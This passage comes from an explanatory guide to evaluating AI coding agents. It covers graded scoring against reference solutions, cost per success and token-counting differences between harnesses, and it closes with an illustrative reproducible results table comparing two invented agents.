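Suppose the reference solution makes a program four times as fast, so $J_{\text{base}} = 1$ and $J_{\text{ref}} = 4$. An agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. A 100-fold speedup would score 3.3, but the formula caps scores at 3 so that a single task can't dominate the average. A fast program that gives wrong results scores 0. Unlike the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0, which reward unfinished work, this score can also reward work that beats the reference.

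Dong and colleagues compared pass/fail and graded scoring on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a pass required matching the median human contestant, the top ten models formed one tier, although nearly half of all runs beat the median. The graded score divided the same ten models into three tiers. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the newest models split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task.

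The graded score doesn't help if few results exceed the reference or pass/fail already separates the agents. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the official pass/fail score separated the agents into four tiers and the graded score into only three. A graded score also requires a task with a measurable quantity. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, but Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. For most repository, desktop and customer service tasks, an evaluator would have to rewrite the task to include a measurable quantity or compare the agents in other ways, such as by cost.

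### Cost per success

The *cost per success* is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose that A and B, the two agents from the paired comparison, have these costs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 500 | 400 | 380 |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| Total cost | $600 | $250 |
| Cost per success | $1.50 | $0.66 |
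| Total if each failure costs another $10 | $1,600 | $1,450 |
| Total if each failure costs another $30 | $3,600 | $3,850 |

B costs less than half as much per success, but that figure doesn't include the cost of its 20 extra failures. A costs $350 more and avoids those failures, so it is cheaper overall only if each failure costs more than $17.50, for example because a person has to finish the task. A's lead is uncertain, and given its interval, this threshold could be anywhere from about $10 to $56.

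Cost comparisons depend on how the harness counts tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, although their pass rates differed by at most eight points. For one model, the figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn in Goose and 26,000 in OpenCode. An agent that sends its instructions and history to the model on every turn could hardly use as few as 750 tokens, so Goose may not count all of them. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports only total tokens, without separating input from output.

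Liu and Han instead counted cached input, new input and output separately, and multiplied each by the developer's list price. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another model it cost three to four times as much. This method is better, provided the evaluator also checks the logs for model calls counted twice.

The evaluator should use the average cost per attempt rather than the median, because a few runs can account for most of the bill. In one of Zhang and colleagues' pairings, the most expensive 5% of coding runs used about 83% of the tokens. A low average can mean that an agent gives up early, so the evaluator should report success alongside cost. Combining them into one score requires an exchange rate between quality and money. When Dong and colleagues varied this rate from 0.5 to 2 on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs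 in the ranking swapped places.

### A results table that others can reproduce

The appendix to SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a good model for reporting. Dan and colleagues list the version of each harness, the network access in each phase of a run and the second at which they stop the agent, and they release the grade of every task. The table below reports invented settings and results for agents A and B in a similar way. A real report would add links to the tasks, the harness settings, the result of each attempt and any trajectories that don't reveal private tasks.

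| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A, released 3 November 2026 | Model B, released 20 October 2026 |
| Reasoning setting | High | High |
| Harness | Harness H 3.2, default prompts | Same |
| Tools | Terminal and file editor, no web search | Same |
| Tasks | All 500 in benchmark T 2.1 | Same |
| Attempts | One per task, and four more on 100 randomly chosen tasks | Same |
| Budget per attempt | 200 model calls, 2 million tokens, 50 minutes; unfinished work is graded | Same |
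| Computing resources per attempt | 4 processors; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 24 GB at most | Same |
| Network access | Only the service that runs the model | Same |
| Retries | One, after a machine fault only; the second attempt counts | Same |
| Grader | Version 2.1.4, hidden tests in a fresh container | Same |
| Dates of the runs | 23–25 November 2026 | Same |
| Missing results | 0 | 2, counted as failures |
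| Valid completions | 493 of 500 (98.6%) | 486 of 500 (97.2%) |
| Tasks solved | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 380 of 500 (76.0%) |
| 95% interval | 76.5–83.5% | 72.3–79.7% |
| Tasks that only this agent solved | 35 | 15 |
| A's lead over B | 4.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7) | |
| At least one success in five, on the 100 tasks | 91% | 90% |
| Five successes in five, on the 100 tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Wrong passes found by reading 50 | 1 | 2 |
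| Wrong failures found by reading 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Average time per attempt | 11 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Cost of the first 500 attempts | $600 | $250 |
| Cost per success | $1.50 | $0.66 |

Another team could start by rerunning B, which costs only $250, and comparing its results with the published ones task by task. If the two sets of results differ on many more tasks than B's own repeated attempts do, the table is probably missing a setting that affects the score.
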